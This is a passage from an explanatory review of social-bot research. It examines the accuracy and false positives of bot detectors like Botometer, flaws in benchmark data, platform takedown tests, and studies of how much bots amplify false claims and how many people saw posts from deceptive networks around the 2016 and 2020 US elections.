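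One study measured Botometer's accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Botometer reached 0.93 at separating American politicians from bots, but only 0.77 with German politicians, and 0.85 on all the accounts together. Its developers had reported 0.94 on their own data, and *Botometer 101* (2022), their guide for social scientists, reports 0.99 for a later version.

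The AUC doesn't depend on how rare bots are, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also resampled their accounts to contain 15 percent bots. At a high cut-off of 0.76, 59 percent of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed 80 percent of the bots. In a sample of 1,000 accounts with 150 bots, it would flag about 30 bots and 21 people, so bots would appear to make up 5 percent of the accounts. If the sample consisted of the German politicians and the declared bots, it would flag about 15 bots and 48 people. The high cut-off, which researchers sometimes choose to be cautious, produced a count that was far too low and a list that still contained many people.

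Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 percent of the mostly English-language declared bots scored above the 0.76 cut-off on some days and below it on others, as did 7 percent of the German politicians and 0.6 percent of the American ones. A study that collected its scores on a single day would be hard to repeat.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians above the cut-off by hand and found one who had, by automatically copying her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that the next version of Botometer performed better than the one they tested, and they still consider the tool useful to researchers who check its results against accounts they have labelled themselves.

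### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that had used Botometer to classify 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of German parties as bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same cut-off 20 months later, they got 51.8 percent. They examined 109 of these supposed bots, evenly spaced through the list of scores, and judged every one to be a false alarm. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough for a score near the maximum.

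They also obtained the list of accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots in a study of vaccine tweets, 197,971 out of 5.1 million. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors, researchers and health organizations. The other five were harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. If the sample is typical, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 people, which is almost the whole list but less than 4 percent of the people it scored. That error rate is lower than the one in the worked example above.

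From this, Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed" and that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Their evidence is strong against bot counts that no one has checked, but weaker for the broader claim. Although they found no bots among 109 accounts, the true share could be almost 3 percent, or several thousand of the 270,572 accounts that Botometer had flagged. They also did not check the accounts that Botometer rated as human, and a bot that imitated a person well enough could have passed their inspection.

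Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that the critics had judged a whole field by one tool, and had tested it partly on public figures, whose staff often run their accounts. Two of the group, Yang and Filippo Menczer, are among Botometer's developers. The group also objects that the critics counted automatic news feeds as human, whereas Botometer counts any partly automated account as a bot. This difference in definition matters for a test on news agencies or politicians, but makes little difference to the vaccine accounts, since 116 of them showed no automation at all. Even if the 11 accounts in the sample that had since disappeared were all bots, only 12 percent of the list would have been bots.

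### Test data that are too easy

In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter a bot score above 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4 percent. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the labelled examples. If so, the tool had learned to classify members of Congress correctly but might not have improved on other accounts.

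Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, show that the standard test data have a similar problem. On one of the most widely used sets, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from people with 98 percent accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so the question worked because of how researchers had collected the accounts, not how bots behave. On another set, asking whether Twitter had verified the account was 82 percent accurate, close to the 87 percent of the best published model. The people who built that set had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

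They then trained classifiers on one set and tested them on the others, and most did no better than guessing. Classifiers trained on all the sets but one usually failed on the remaining set too, except where the sets shared accounts or came from the same research group. For example, a classifier trained on the other sets averaged 55 percent accuracy across bots and people on the set with the verified accounts, where guessing would give 50.

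Cresci and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a simple rule fitted to one data set with a general tool, because the rule will naturally do well on that set while the tool has to cope with many kinds of bot. They argue that differences between data sets are unavoidable, because the bots in each set often come from one operator and share that operator's habits. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, since operators hide them. Cresci and colleagues also accuse their critics of attacking a claim that no expert makes, that bot detection is solved, but Hays and colleagues explicitly say that researchers in the field don't believe this. The two sides agree that a high benchmark score doesn't show how well a tool will work on bots it wasn't trained on.

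### How many accounts are bots

The best-known estimate, from a 2017 study, is that bots made up 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts. Twitter said that bots were fewer than 5 percent of its "monetizable" users, those who could be shown advertisements, which Elon Musk disputed while negotiating to buy the company in 2022. The two estimates do not contradict each other because they cover different groups of accounts, and a bot that posts through a software connection may never be counted as a user who sees advertisements. Varol, who led the 2017 study, argues in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2023) that nobody can compare such figures until the people who produce them agree on definitions and methods. False positives can also inflate an estimate. If the true share is near 5 percent, a false-positive rate of 10 percent is enough to produce an estimate between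 9 and 15 percent.

### Looking for coordination

Classifiers examine one account at a time, so they can miss a deceptive online network whose members each look ordinary. Researchers can instead compare accounts with each other. As Yang and colleagues explain, researchers choose a measure of similarity, such as how many of the same posts two accounts share or how often they act at the same moment, and then group the accounts that score highest on it. This method doesn't need labelled examples, so it can find new kinds of bot. It can also find paid writers, because it looks for organization rather than automation.

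If two accounts each share 20 posts at random from 1,000 in circulation, they will have 0.4 posts in common on average, so chance is not a believable explanation for having 15 in common. But two supporters of the same party who each share 20 of its 25 posts will have about 16 in common without coordinating. Similar timing is better evidence of coordination, especially if accounts repeatedly share the same post within seconds of each other. Even then, 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a million will occur about 50 times.

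Ordinary people do many things that look coordinated. Some mobile game players use the game's app to tweet their progress in return for a reward. Political activists organize "follow trains", in which they all follow one another to gain followers quickly, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that some of Botometer's labelled bots were labelled for this reason. In the vaccine study, about 177,000 people had retweeted the same appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog.

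The method also misses networks whose members don't share the behaviour the researchers chose to measure. For example, Cresci and colleagues note that a detector built to find synchronized retweeting would probably be useless against bots that only inflate people's follower counts. Researchers must also choose how much similarity is suspicious, so the problem of the cut-off remains. Nobody has a complete list of hidden networks to check the results against, so the share this method misses is unknown.

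### What platforms can see

Platforms can see evidence that outsiders lack, such as the phone number, device and internet address behind an account, when its owner logs in, and which other accounts use the same device. They can also act before an account has posted anything. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta says it blocks millions of attempts to create fake Facebook accounts every day and often finds others within minutes.

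Meta's published figures are still hard to interpret. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. Its definition of a fake account includes a personal profile made for a business or a pet, so these percentages don't measure the share of bots. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) also reports that Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter and found 99.9 percent of them before any user reported them. The 99.9 percent covers only accounts that Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts Meta missed.

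Researchers outside Twitter lost much of their evidence about bots in 2023. Twitter had let them collect public data for free through its API (application programming interface), the connection that outside software uses to read and post tweets, but in February it announced that access would cost at least $100 a month. WIRED's *Twitter's API crackdown will hit more than just bots* (2023) quotes Musk as saying that the charge would "clean things up greatly" by deterring bots. According to Yang and colleagues, many research projects stopped or paused, including studies of bots.

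Botometer can no longer look up an account and score it. It now supplies stored scores from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API* (2024), a notice from the Indiana group OSoMe. Anyone who wants a new score has to provide the account's data. Researchers can still use the stored scores to study the 2016 and 2020 elections, but there are none for accounts opened since June 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, but Yang and colleagues were unsure, when they wrote, whether this would work in practice.

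### Buying fake engagement to see what platforms remove

Researchers can avoid the problem of labels by buying fake activity themselves, because then they know it is fake. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has done this regularly since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts with no political content, and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers. They received about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 accounts. The report gives the price as €252, but it gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so it is unclear which test the figure applies to.

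They then checked how many of the accounts had gone after five weeks and how much of the fake engagement had gone after four:

| Platform | Accounts removed | Engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (they give both) |

The average platform removed 50 percent of the accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, so the posts still looked popular.

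Five days after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X removed 2.5 percent and VKontakte 2 percent, possibly because these platforms had already removed the accounts that were easiest to find. TikTok removed the fake engagement on posts that the researchers sent to it directly, but not on the rest.

The test measures how many fake accounts each platform catches, but not how many real people it removes by mistake, so a platform that deleted everyone would get a perfect result. The purchased accounts are cheap ones that sellers use for many customers at once, so platforms probably catch fewer of the accounts that a careful political operator runs. The test is still a useful check on Meta's figure of 99.9 percent, since 61 percent of the purchased Facebook accounts were still there after five weeks. It also weakens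 Gallwitz and Kreil's suggestion that malicious bots may hardly exist, because some of the accounts had reposted political material, including attacks on the Biden administration and praise for the Chinese military.

### Accounts that post text written by language models

Some detectors rely on the language of posts, such as mistakes typical of people writing in a foreign language. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, expected language models to make such clues less useful, so they built a detector that ignores text. It records the order in which an account tweets, retweets, replies or stays silent, and how other users respond. A neural network classifies each stretch of this record as more like a paid troll's or an ordinary user's, and the account's score is the share classified as a troll's.

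The detection method had an AUC of 0.91 on 342 Russian trolls from the 2016 US election and 1,981 ordinary users. On accounts from other campaigns, the AUC fell to 0.80. The test included only accounts with at least ten actions and ten responses from other people. The method therefore can't judge new accounts or accounts that nobody answers, which include many fake ones.

Behaviour may also be becoming a weaker clue. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's analysis of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that they now post half as much and more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person would when sleeping. The company's own models were right about 86 percent of the accounts they flagged and detected 83 percent of those they were designed to find. But the models cover only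 accounts that openly favour Russia or China at least some of the time, which would exclude an account that posts only about American politics.

Neither analysis measured how often a detector recognizes text written by a language model. The StratCom test came closer by comparing AI-generated posts with human-written ones. Purchased engagement arrived faster on the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, but faster on the human-written posts on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting, but it could equally reflect how the sellers work. The test does not provide an error rate for detection.

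Even an accurate detector of machine-written text would not reliably distinguish bots from people. Two Six Technologies thinks the covert accounts probably use AI to translate their posts, but many ordinary users do too.

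## How much bots amplify false claims

The best-known estimate of how much likely bots contribute to the spread of false stories comes from the Indiana University group that built Botometer. For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected every public tweet that linked to articles from 120 low-credibility sources between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, a period that includes the US presidential election. They found 13.6 million tweets linking to 389,569 articles. For comparison, they collected 1.1 million tweets linking to 15,053 articles by seven fact-checking organizations.

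The researchers read a random sample of the low-credibility articles and could verify fewer than 15 percent. The rest were not all false, because the researchers also counted satire and claims they could neither confirm nor refute as misinformation.

### A few accounts with many posts

Shao and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles. Botometer scored 915 of them, as the other 85 had disappeared or gone private. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classed 54 accounts, or 6 percent, as bots. According to Shao and colleagues' 2017 preprint, which gives the counts behind the published percentages, these 54 accounts posted 3,587 of the sample's 11,656 tweets linking to low-credibility articles, or 31 percent. That is about 66 tweets for each likely bot and nine for each of the other accounts. The 54 accounts posted only 4 of the sample's 598 tweets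 linking to fact-checks.

The 31 percent figure is based on 54 accounts, so a few extremely active ones could have changed it a lot. Some of the 54 may also have been very active people whom Botometer mistook for bots. The figure is a share of tweets, so if few people followed the bots, it would overstate their share of what people saw.

The researchers then scored 961 of the 1,000 "super-spreaders", the accounts that had posted the most links. Botometer classed 33 percent as bots, more than five times the share in the random sample, and the rest as human. Some accounts had posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times, which a person is unlikely to do by hand.

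### First seconds, famous names and human retweets

Shao and colleagues studied when bots shared the 1,000 most viral low-credibility stories on Twitter. They sampled 60,000 accounts that had shared these stories and divided the first hour after each story appeared into intervals. Accounts likely to be bots were most common in the first few seconds. The researchers conjecture that this early activity exposes many users to a story and so makes it more likely to go viral.

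They also found that the accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention or reply to users with more followers than other accounts did. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim that illegal immigrants had cast millions of votes. They suggest that operators may hope a famous user will think the story is widely shared and pass it on. The bots do not seem to have targeted swing states. Many gave a state in their profiles, but they were, if anything, slightly more active in states where the race was less close.

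People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. Shao and colleagues also found that when one low-credibility article had more bot tweets than another, its human tweets were higher by a larger factor. For example, if bots posted 10 tweets about one article and 100 about another, people might post 100 about the first and 1,600 about the second. The researchers read this as amplification, in which each bit of bot activity triggers a disproportionate amount of human sharing. For fact-checks, human and bot tweets rose in proportion.

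Finally, they simulated removing accounts from a network of 227,363 users who had retweeted low-credibility links, or had their own retweeted, before the election. Removing the most retweeted accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, reduced the spread most. Removing likely bots was the next best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. According to Science News' *How Twitter bots get people to spread fake news*, deleting the 10,000 likeliest bots, about 4 percent of the network, cut retweets of low-credibility links by about 70 percent.

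### False news without the bots

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied individual claims rather than websites. They traced the spread on Twitter, from 2006 to 2017, of claims that six fact-checking organizations had judged true, false or mixed. Each independent post of a claim, together with all its retweets, formed a cascade. They collected about 126,000 cascades, in which about 3 million people had posted more than 4.5 million times.

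Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after controlling for the original poster's follower count, activity, account age and verified status. Cascades of true claims rarely involved more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades involved between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Users who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average, so popularity can't explain the difference. False claims were less similar to the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. The researchers suggest that novelty attracts retweets, but do not claim to have shown that it causes them.

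Fact-checkers may pick unusual claims, so three students judged a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly identical.

To test whether bots explain why false news spreads further than true news, Vosoughi and colleagues used an early version of Botometer to find and remove bots before their analysis. When they put the bots back, true and false claims both spread faster by roughly the same amount, so the gap remained. It also remained when they deleted every cascade started by a bot, including the human retweets, and when they used a second detector and different cut-offs. They conclude that the gap exists because people are more likely to share false news.

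### How both findings can hold

The two studies measure different things. Suppose people share a false claim 1,700 times and a true one 1,000 times, and bots add 30 percent to each. The totals are 2,210 and 1,300. Bots account for almost a quarter of the false claim's shares, but the false claim is shared 1.7 times as often as the true one with or without them. Bots can therefore supply a large part of the traffic, as Shao and colleagues found, without being the reason false claims spread more than true ones.

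The bots in Shao and colleagues' sample ignored fact-checks, while those in the other study sped up true and false claims alike. These findings need not conflict, because a fact-check is usually an article that debunks a false claim, and accounts that promote a conspiracy site have an obvious reason to skip it. Accurate news would be a better comparison, but Shao and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of it, in which mainstream outlets did not get the same systematic support from bots.

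Shao and colleagues raise a more serious objection: Vosoughi and colleagues overlooked bots that reshare what people have posted. Suppose a person posts a false story, a bot retweets it, and ten of the bot's followers retweet it in turn. Removing the bot from the data removes one retweet and leaves ten that might never have happened without it. Deleting the cascades that bots started doesn't help, because a person started this one. The objection is sound, so removing bots from the data doesn't show how claims would have spread if the bots had never existed. But this hidden effect could explain the gap between true and false claims only if it were much stronger for false ones, and the effect that Vosoughi and colleagues could measure was about equal for both.

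### Bots in the wider conversation

Neither study measured how much of the general political discussion came from bots. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, collected 20.7 million election tweets that 2.8 million users posted between 16 September and 21 October 2016. They estimated that about 400,000 of these users (15 percent) were bots and that these bots posted 3.8 million of the tweets (19 percent).

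Bessi and Ferrara's estimate that about 15 percent of users were bots is mostly an extrapolation. They scored only the 50,000 most active accounts, found 7,183 with a score above 0.5, and assumed that bots were equally common among the other 2.7 million users. Those 7,183 accounts had posted 2.3 million tweets, 11 percent of the total. If bots are more common among the busiest accounts, as they were among the super-spreaders, the true share of users was well below 15 percent. Bessi and Ferrara also didn't check whether the tweets were true, so their estimate covers bots' part in the discussion, not in spreading falsehoods.

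As in Shao and colleagues' study, people retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted each other, but they replied to other people roughly ten times as often as to bots. In an ordinary week, people posted 5,000 to 10,000 tweets an hour and bots 1,000 to 2,000. After the debates, people posted 60,000 to 80,000 an hour, while bots peaked at about 10,000. The bots posted more steadily, and the big surges came from people reacting to the televised debates.

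González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, compared bots with accounts that Twitter had verified as authentic and of public interest. They collected tweets by about 630,000 users around the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017 and by about 880,000 users during the Gilets Jaunes protests of late 2018. Fewer than 1 percent of the accounts were verified and behaved partly like bots. These accounts belonged to news organizations, journalists and public figures, and users retweeted them far more than chance would predict. Unverified bots were only slightly more central in the retweet network than ordinary people, after allowing for followers and activity. Unverified bots produced more material in total because there were many more of them.

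Their classifier labelled about 40 percent of all users as unverified bots, far more than the 12 percent of users that Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues classed as bots in their own Gilets Jaunes data. If many of the 40 percent were people, the "bots" would look more like ordinary users than real bots do, and the estimate of bots' average influence could be too high or too low. The finding about verified accounts is safer, since Twitter's badge identified them and the classifier only had to separate bots from people among the badge holders.

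### Did bots cause the spread or join it?

Bots shared many low-credibility stories within the first few seconds, and many of those stories went viral. This doesn't establish that the bots made them go viral, because Shao and colleagues examined early sharing only for the 1,000 most viral stories. Suppose that websites publish 10,000 articles, that bots post 9,000 of them within seconds, and that 1 percent of articles go viral whatever the bots do. A researcher who looked only at the 100 viral articles would find early bots on about 90 of them, even though articles with and without early bots went viral at the same rate (90 of 9,000 and 10 of 1,000). To show that early bots matter, researchers would have to compare similar articles with and without them, including the many that didn't spread.

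Bots would also tend to share an article early even if they had no effect on how far it spread. A program that watches a website can post a new article within seconds, while a person has to find it and decide to share it.

Human tweets may grow faster than bot tweets because bots trigger human sharing. Another possible explanation is that an article's appeal determines how many people share it, while bots post a more nearly constant amount about everything their favourite sites publish. In either case, bots would account for a smaller share of tweets about popular articles, as Shao and colleagues report in their preprint. In the example with 10 and 100 bot tweets, that share falls from 9 percent to 6 percent. The contrast with fact-checks doesn't show which explanation is right, because operators choose which articles their bots promote.

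When the researchers simulated removing bots, they deleted each account along with all the retweets of its posts, which assumes that the people who retweeted it would otherwise have shared nothing. Some of them would have seen the same article through someone else. The 70 percent figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what removing those accounts would have achieved at the time, before allowing for replacement bots.

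González-Bailón and De Domenico examined whether bots follow or lead by comparing how prominent news outlets were on Twitter during the two events with the size of their web audiences. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web were retweeted by more bots, but also by more people. Bots' share of the accounts retweeting an outlet was not linked to its higher rank on Twitter. The larger number of bots reflected the outlets' popularity with accounts of every kind.

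This is good evidence that bots did not distort which outlets stood out, but it concerns established news sites, not false stories. It also doesn't rule out that bots attracted the people, in which case both numbers would rise together and the share would stay flat.

Twitter's deletion of a large number of malicious bots in July 2018 would give a cleaner test, because politicians had no say in which bots were removed. *Fake It 'Til You Make It* (Castanho Silva and Proksch, 2020) used the purge to see which members of the European Union's parliaments had benefited from bots, and found that the loss of followers was concentrated among the radical right. The study measured followers, not the spread of claims, but researchers could use the same design to study spread. They could compare how much people shared from sites that lost many of their bots and from sites that lost few, before and after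 the purge. If bots had been causing human sharing, it should have fallen most at the sites that lost the most bots.

The case that bots cause amplification is stronger for Twitter's list of trending topics, because accounts that put a topic there change what others see even if nobody retweets them. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL found that fake and hijacked accounts had manipulated the list heavily for at least five years, according to The American Spectator's *Twitter's Trending Topics Often Fake, Steered by Bots*. This manipulation doesn't by itself show how many users believed or repeated anything because of it.

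### Who set the agenda in Ohio

Another way to look for influence is to see who raises an issue first. In *Social Bots as Agenda-Builders*, Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues (2026) did this for the 2022 midterm campaigns in Ohio. They collected 935,021 tweets from May to November by 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public and 2,064 accounts that a detector called Tweetbotornot classed as bots. They sorted the tweets into 17 issues by keyword and scored their tone with software.

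They then applied a Granger test, which asks whether one series of events helps to predict another. With daily counts, for example, the test fits an equation of the form

campaign tweets today = a × campaign tweets yesterday + b × bot tweets yesterday + error

If b is reliably different from zero, yesterday's bot tweets help predict today's campaign tweets, even after accounting for the campaigns' own past tweets. The reverse test shows whether campaign tweets predict bot tweets.

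Bots' attention to an issue predicted the campaigns' attention on four of the 17 issues, and the press's and the public's on one each. The public's attention predicted the bots' on eight, so bots followed the public's choice of issues more than they led anyone else's. If the researchers used the customary 5 percent threshold, 17 tests would produce about one positive result by chance, so the single results for the press and the public could be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for four positive results, and a much less likely one for eight.

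The bots' tweets were better predictors of tone. They predicted both positive and negative sentiment in the campaigns' tweets, and the effect was about twice as strong for negative sentiment. The bots had almost no effect on newspapers. In *Study: How bots influence Ohio elections on social media*, Arceneaux told Donaldson (2026) that the bots "to a certain extent elbowed the campaigns" into discussing issues more than they might have wanted. In a summary published by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, the researchers call the bots' impact moderate.

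"Granger causality" is a misleading name, because the test establishes only that one thing tends to come before another. Suppose a court makes a controversial ruling on Monday. Bots post angry tweets about it that afternoon, and campaigns respond on Tuesday, after their staff have agreed on what to say. Monday's bot tweets will predict Tuesday's campaign tweets even if no one in any campaign has seen them. When groups react to the same event at different speeds, the fastest can appear to lead the others, and automated accounts will usually be the fastest. This is a realistic concern because the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, in the middle of the study period. Differences in reaction time are equally a problem for the finding that the public led the bots.

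The same kind of analysis has given different results elsewhere. Zhao, a communication researcher at Beijing Normal University, studied posts about the trade dispute between China and the United States and found that the bots' choice of issues influenced the public's. Bots and the public also influenced each other in how they described those issues. *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources in a controversial online debate* (2022) briefly reviews this research and notes that results depend strongly on the case and that some studies found many bots but little effect on the conversation.

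### Old data and a changed platform

Apart from the Ohio study, whose data end in November 2022, the main studies describe Twitter in 2018 or earlier. Their results are historical, and outside researchers would find the studies hard to repeat now that X charges for data.

When González-Bailón and De Domenico found that verified accounts were more central than bots, verified accounts were a small group whose identity Twitter had checked. X now sells the badge by subscription, so a bot's operator can buy one, and comparing verified accounts with bots would no longer separate the same two groups. Feeds also rely more on recommended posts now. Early activity by bots could therefore matter more than it did in 2016 if the ranking software counts it as genuine interest, or less if the software now filters it out.

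Arceneaux believes that advances in AI have made the problem worse since 2022, but the Ohio data can't show this. Bessi and Ferrara's finding that people seldom replied to bots is the result most likely to be out of date. They thought the bots of 2016 were too crude to hold a meaningful discussion, but accounts run by language models can now hold one.

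## How many people see content from fake accounts

Shao and colleagues could count every public retweet of a low-credibility article, but not how many people saw it. Only platforms have records of what appears on their users' screens, and they seldom let outsiders analyse those records. Researchers have usually had to estimate exposure from who shared a post and who followed the account behind it.

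### Why shares and followers are poor substitutes

People read in private but share in public, where they choose links partly with their reputation in mind. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), cites a study that measured how this affects estimates of traffic to fake news sites. These sites received 7 percent of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent of clicks in representative data. Using only the popular public links would therefore overestimate the sites' share of clicks almost threefold.

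Estimates based on follower lists can overstate or understate how many posts people see. Suppose a user follows accounts that together post 1,000 items a day, but sees only the 100 that ranking software selects. An estimate from the follower list would count all 1,000 as seen. It would also miss posts the user sees because a friend reshared them or the platform recommended them.

### The figure of 126 million

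The best-known estimate of exposure to fake accounts came from Facebook. In October 2017 its general counsel, Colin Stretch, prepared testimony for Congress saying that posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency might have reached 126 million people. According to *Russia posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, the agency published the posts on 120 pages between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook delivered them directly to the feeds of about 29 million people, and sharing accounted for the rest of the estimate.

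Facebook did not know how many of the 126 million people had seen a post. WTVR (2017), an American television station, reported that some had scrolled past and others had not logged in on the day a post was in their feed. The period also runs nine months past the election, so some of these people may have received their first post after voting.

Stretch also testified that the posts made up 0.004 percent of the content in the News Feed, or one item in 25,000. Budak and colleagues complain that journalists and researchers quoted the 126 million figure far more often. But the smaller figure can also mislead, because it divides the agency's posts by everything that all users saw. It would be just as low if a few thousand people had seen the posts every day.

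### Counting what appeared on screens

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later gave a group of academics much better data as part of a joint project on the 2020 US election. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to count views of posts from 49 deceptive online networks, all of which Meta had removed by November 2021. The count covers 26 June 2020 to 15 February 2021.

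A post counted as viewed on Facebook if it was visible for more than a quarter of a second. On Instagram, a single pixel on the screen for any length of time was enough. Reach in this study therefore means the number of people who had a post appear on their screen, many of whom will not have read it.

The networks' posts reached at least 36.8 million adult Facebook users in the United States, and another half a million saw only the networks' advertisements. These two groups were about 15 percent of the 250 million adults who used Facebook in the period. On Instagram, the networks reached 3 million users, or 2 percent.

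### Three networks and two million resharers

Three of the 49 networks reached more than 70 percent of the people who saw anything from any of them. The largest was Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that ran fake profiles on behalf of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization. The other two operated from Kosovo and used politics to attract traffic that earned them money. The table gives their reach on Facebook, with two smaller networks for comparison. Some users saw posts both ways, so the last two columns can add up to more than the total.

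| Network | Facebook accounts, pages and groups | Users reached | Directly | Through other people's reshares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge (US) | 261 | 13.4 million | 1.3 million | 13.0 million |
| Kosovo, using a hacked comedy page | 7 | 10.5 million | 3.6 million | 7.7 million |
| Kosovo, using a fake American | 13 | 9.7 million | 0.5 million | 9.4 million |
| Pakistan | 676 | 2.4 million | 2.3 million | 0.2 million |
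| Internet Research Agency (Russia) | 15 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |

The number of accounts in a network was a poor predictor of how many people it reached. Seven accounts in Kosovo reached more than four times as many people as 676 in Pakistan, mainly because ordinary users reshared the Kosovo accounts' posts. About 12 million of the people who saw Rally Forge's posts were outside its direct audience. Fewer than 6 percent of viewers, or about 2 million people, reshared anything from a network.

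The Russian networks with political aims were much smaller. Meta identified five, which together reached at most about 55,000 Facebook users, although Russian interference had dominated public concern since 2016.

Appel and colleagues conclude that removing the networks may not be enough unless platforms also address why people reshare the networks' posts. They could not tell whether the networks had deliberately targeted users with large audiences. Instagram is a partial exception to the pattern, because one network, run from Mexico and Venezuela, directly reached 95 percent of the viewers on that platform. But the Instagram data include only the networks' own posts, so they miss any spread through reshares.

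### How little most viewers saw

Facebook users viewed the networks' posts 175 million times over almost eight months, or fewer than five times per viewer. The most exposed 1 percent of Facebook's active users, about 2.5 million people, accounted for 55 percent of the views. They averaged about 38 views each, or five a month, while the other 34 million viewers averaged two or three in total.

On Instagram, the top 1 percent of users accounted for 96 percent of views. The share is this high largely because only 1.9 percent of Instagram users saw anything from the networks, which means the top 1 percent includes more than half of all viewers.

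Appel and colleagues also had individual records for people who had agreed to take part in research. Among participants who saw any content from deceptive networks in the 41 days before the election, that content made up 0.3 percent of the political posts they viewed on average, and 3 percent at the 99th percentile. Someone who scrolled past 250 posts a day, a tenth of them political (slightly more than the real proportion on Facebook at the time), would see about 1,000 political posts over 41 days. About three of those would come from a deceptive network at the average share, and about 30 at the 99th percentile.

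Azzimonti and Fernandes also had 15 percent of their simulated population follow bots. But those bots far outweighed the honest news, while the networks on Facebook supplied only a few of every thousand political posts. Research volunteers may see less of this material than other users, but they would have to be extremely unusual to account for a gap that large.

### Who the viewers were

Viewers were older and more conservative than Facebook users in general, and spent more time on the site. They were also more likely to be among the fifth of users who saw the most content from untrustworthy sources. These differences held whether the network was run for money or political influence, and whether people saw its posts directly or through a reshare.

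People who spend more time on Facebook see more of everything, which explains part of this pattern. The finding about politics is less certain than the one about age. Meta's software estimated each user's ideology from demographic details and from the content and pages the user engaged with. When the researchers compared these estimates with survey answers, only 59 percent of the users labelled conservative described themselves that way. Someone who often reacted to posts like Rally Forge's would also have been more likely to be labelled conservative.

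### Most of the networks wanted money

Meta classified 13 of the networks as attempts to manipulate public debate and 36 as businesses. The businesses reached 27.7 million Facebook users and the political networks 15.3 million, with some overlap. Appel and colleagues describe eight of the businesses in their supplement. A typical one used fake accounts to post links to a website full of advertisements and articles copied from Fox News or another American outlet. The operators of the hacked comedy page posted memes unrelated to politics as well as links to copied articles. Politics and social issues made up 32 percent of the business networks' own posts on Facebook, compared with 65 percent for the political networks.

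Many of the 37 million viewers therefore saw nothing false, and some saw nothing political. The deception was about who was posting. Someone who read a copied Fox News article got the same message as a reader of the original, and the account's operator profited from the visit.

The accounts were not all bots, either. Meta looks for coordination and false identities, which do not require automation, and Rally Forge's workers each ran several fake personas. Appel and colleagues do not report how many of the accounts were automated. An estimated 37 million people saw posts from deceptive networks, but nobody knows how many of them saw posts from social bots.

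### What the count leaves out

Appel and colleagues regard their totals as a lower bound. The totals exclude networks that Meta never discovered and business networks that its automatic systems removed without an investigation. An informal group of staff had identified the 36 networks in the study, and Meta had deleted most or all of the data for three of them. The totals also exclude comments, although Rally Forge relied on them heavily. However, counting a person with two accounts as two users raises the totals.

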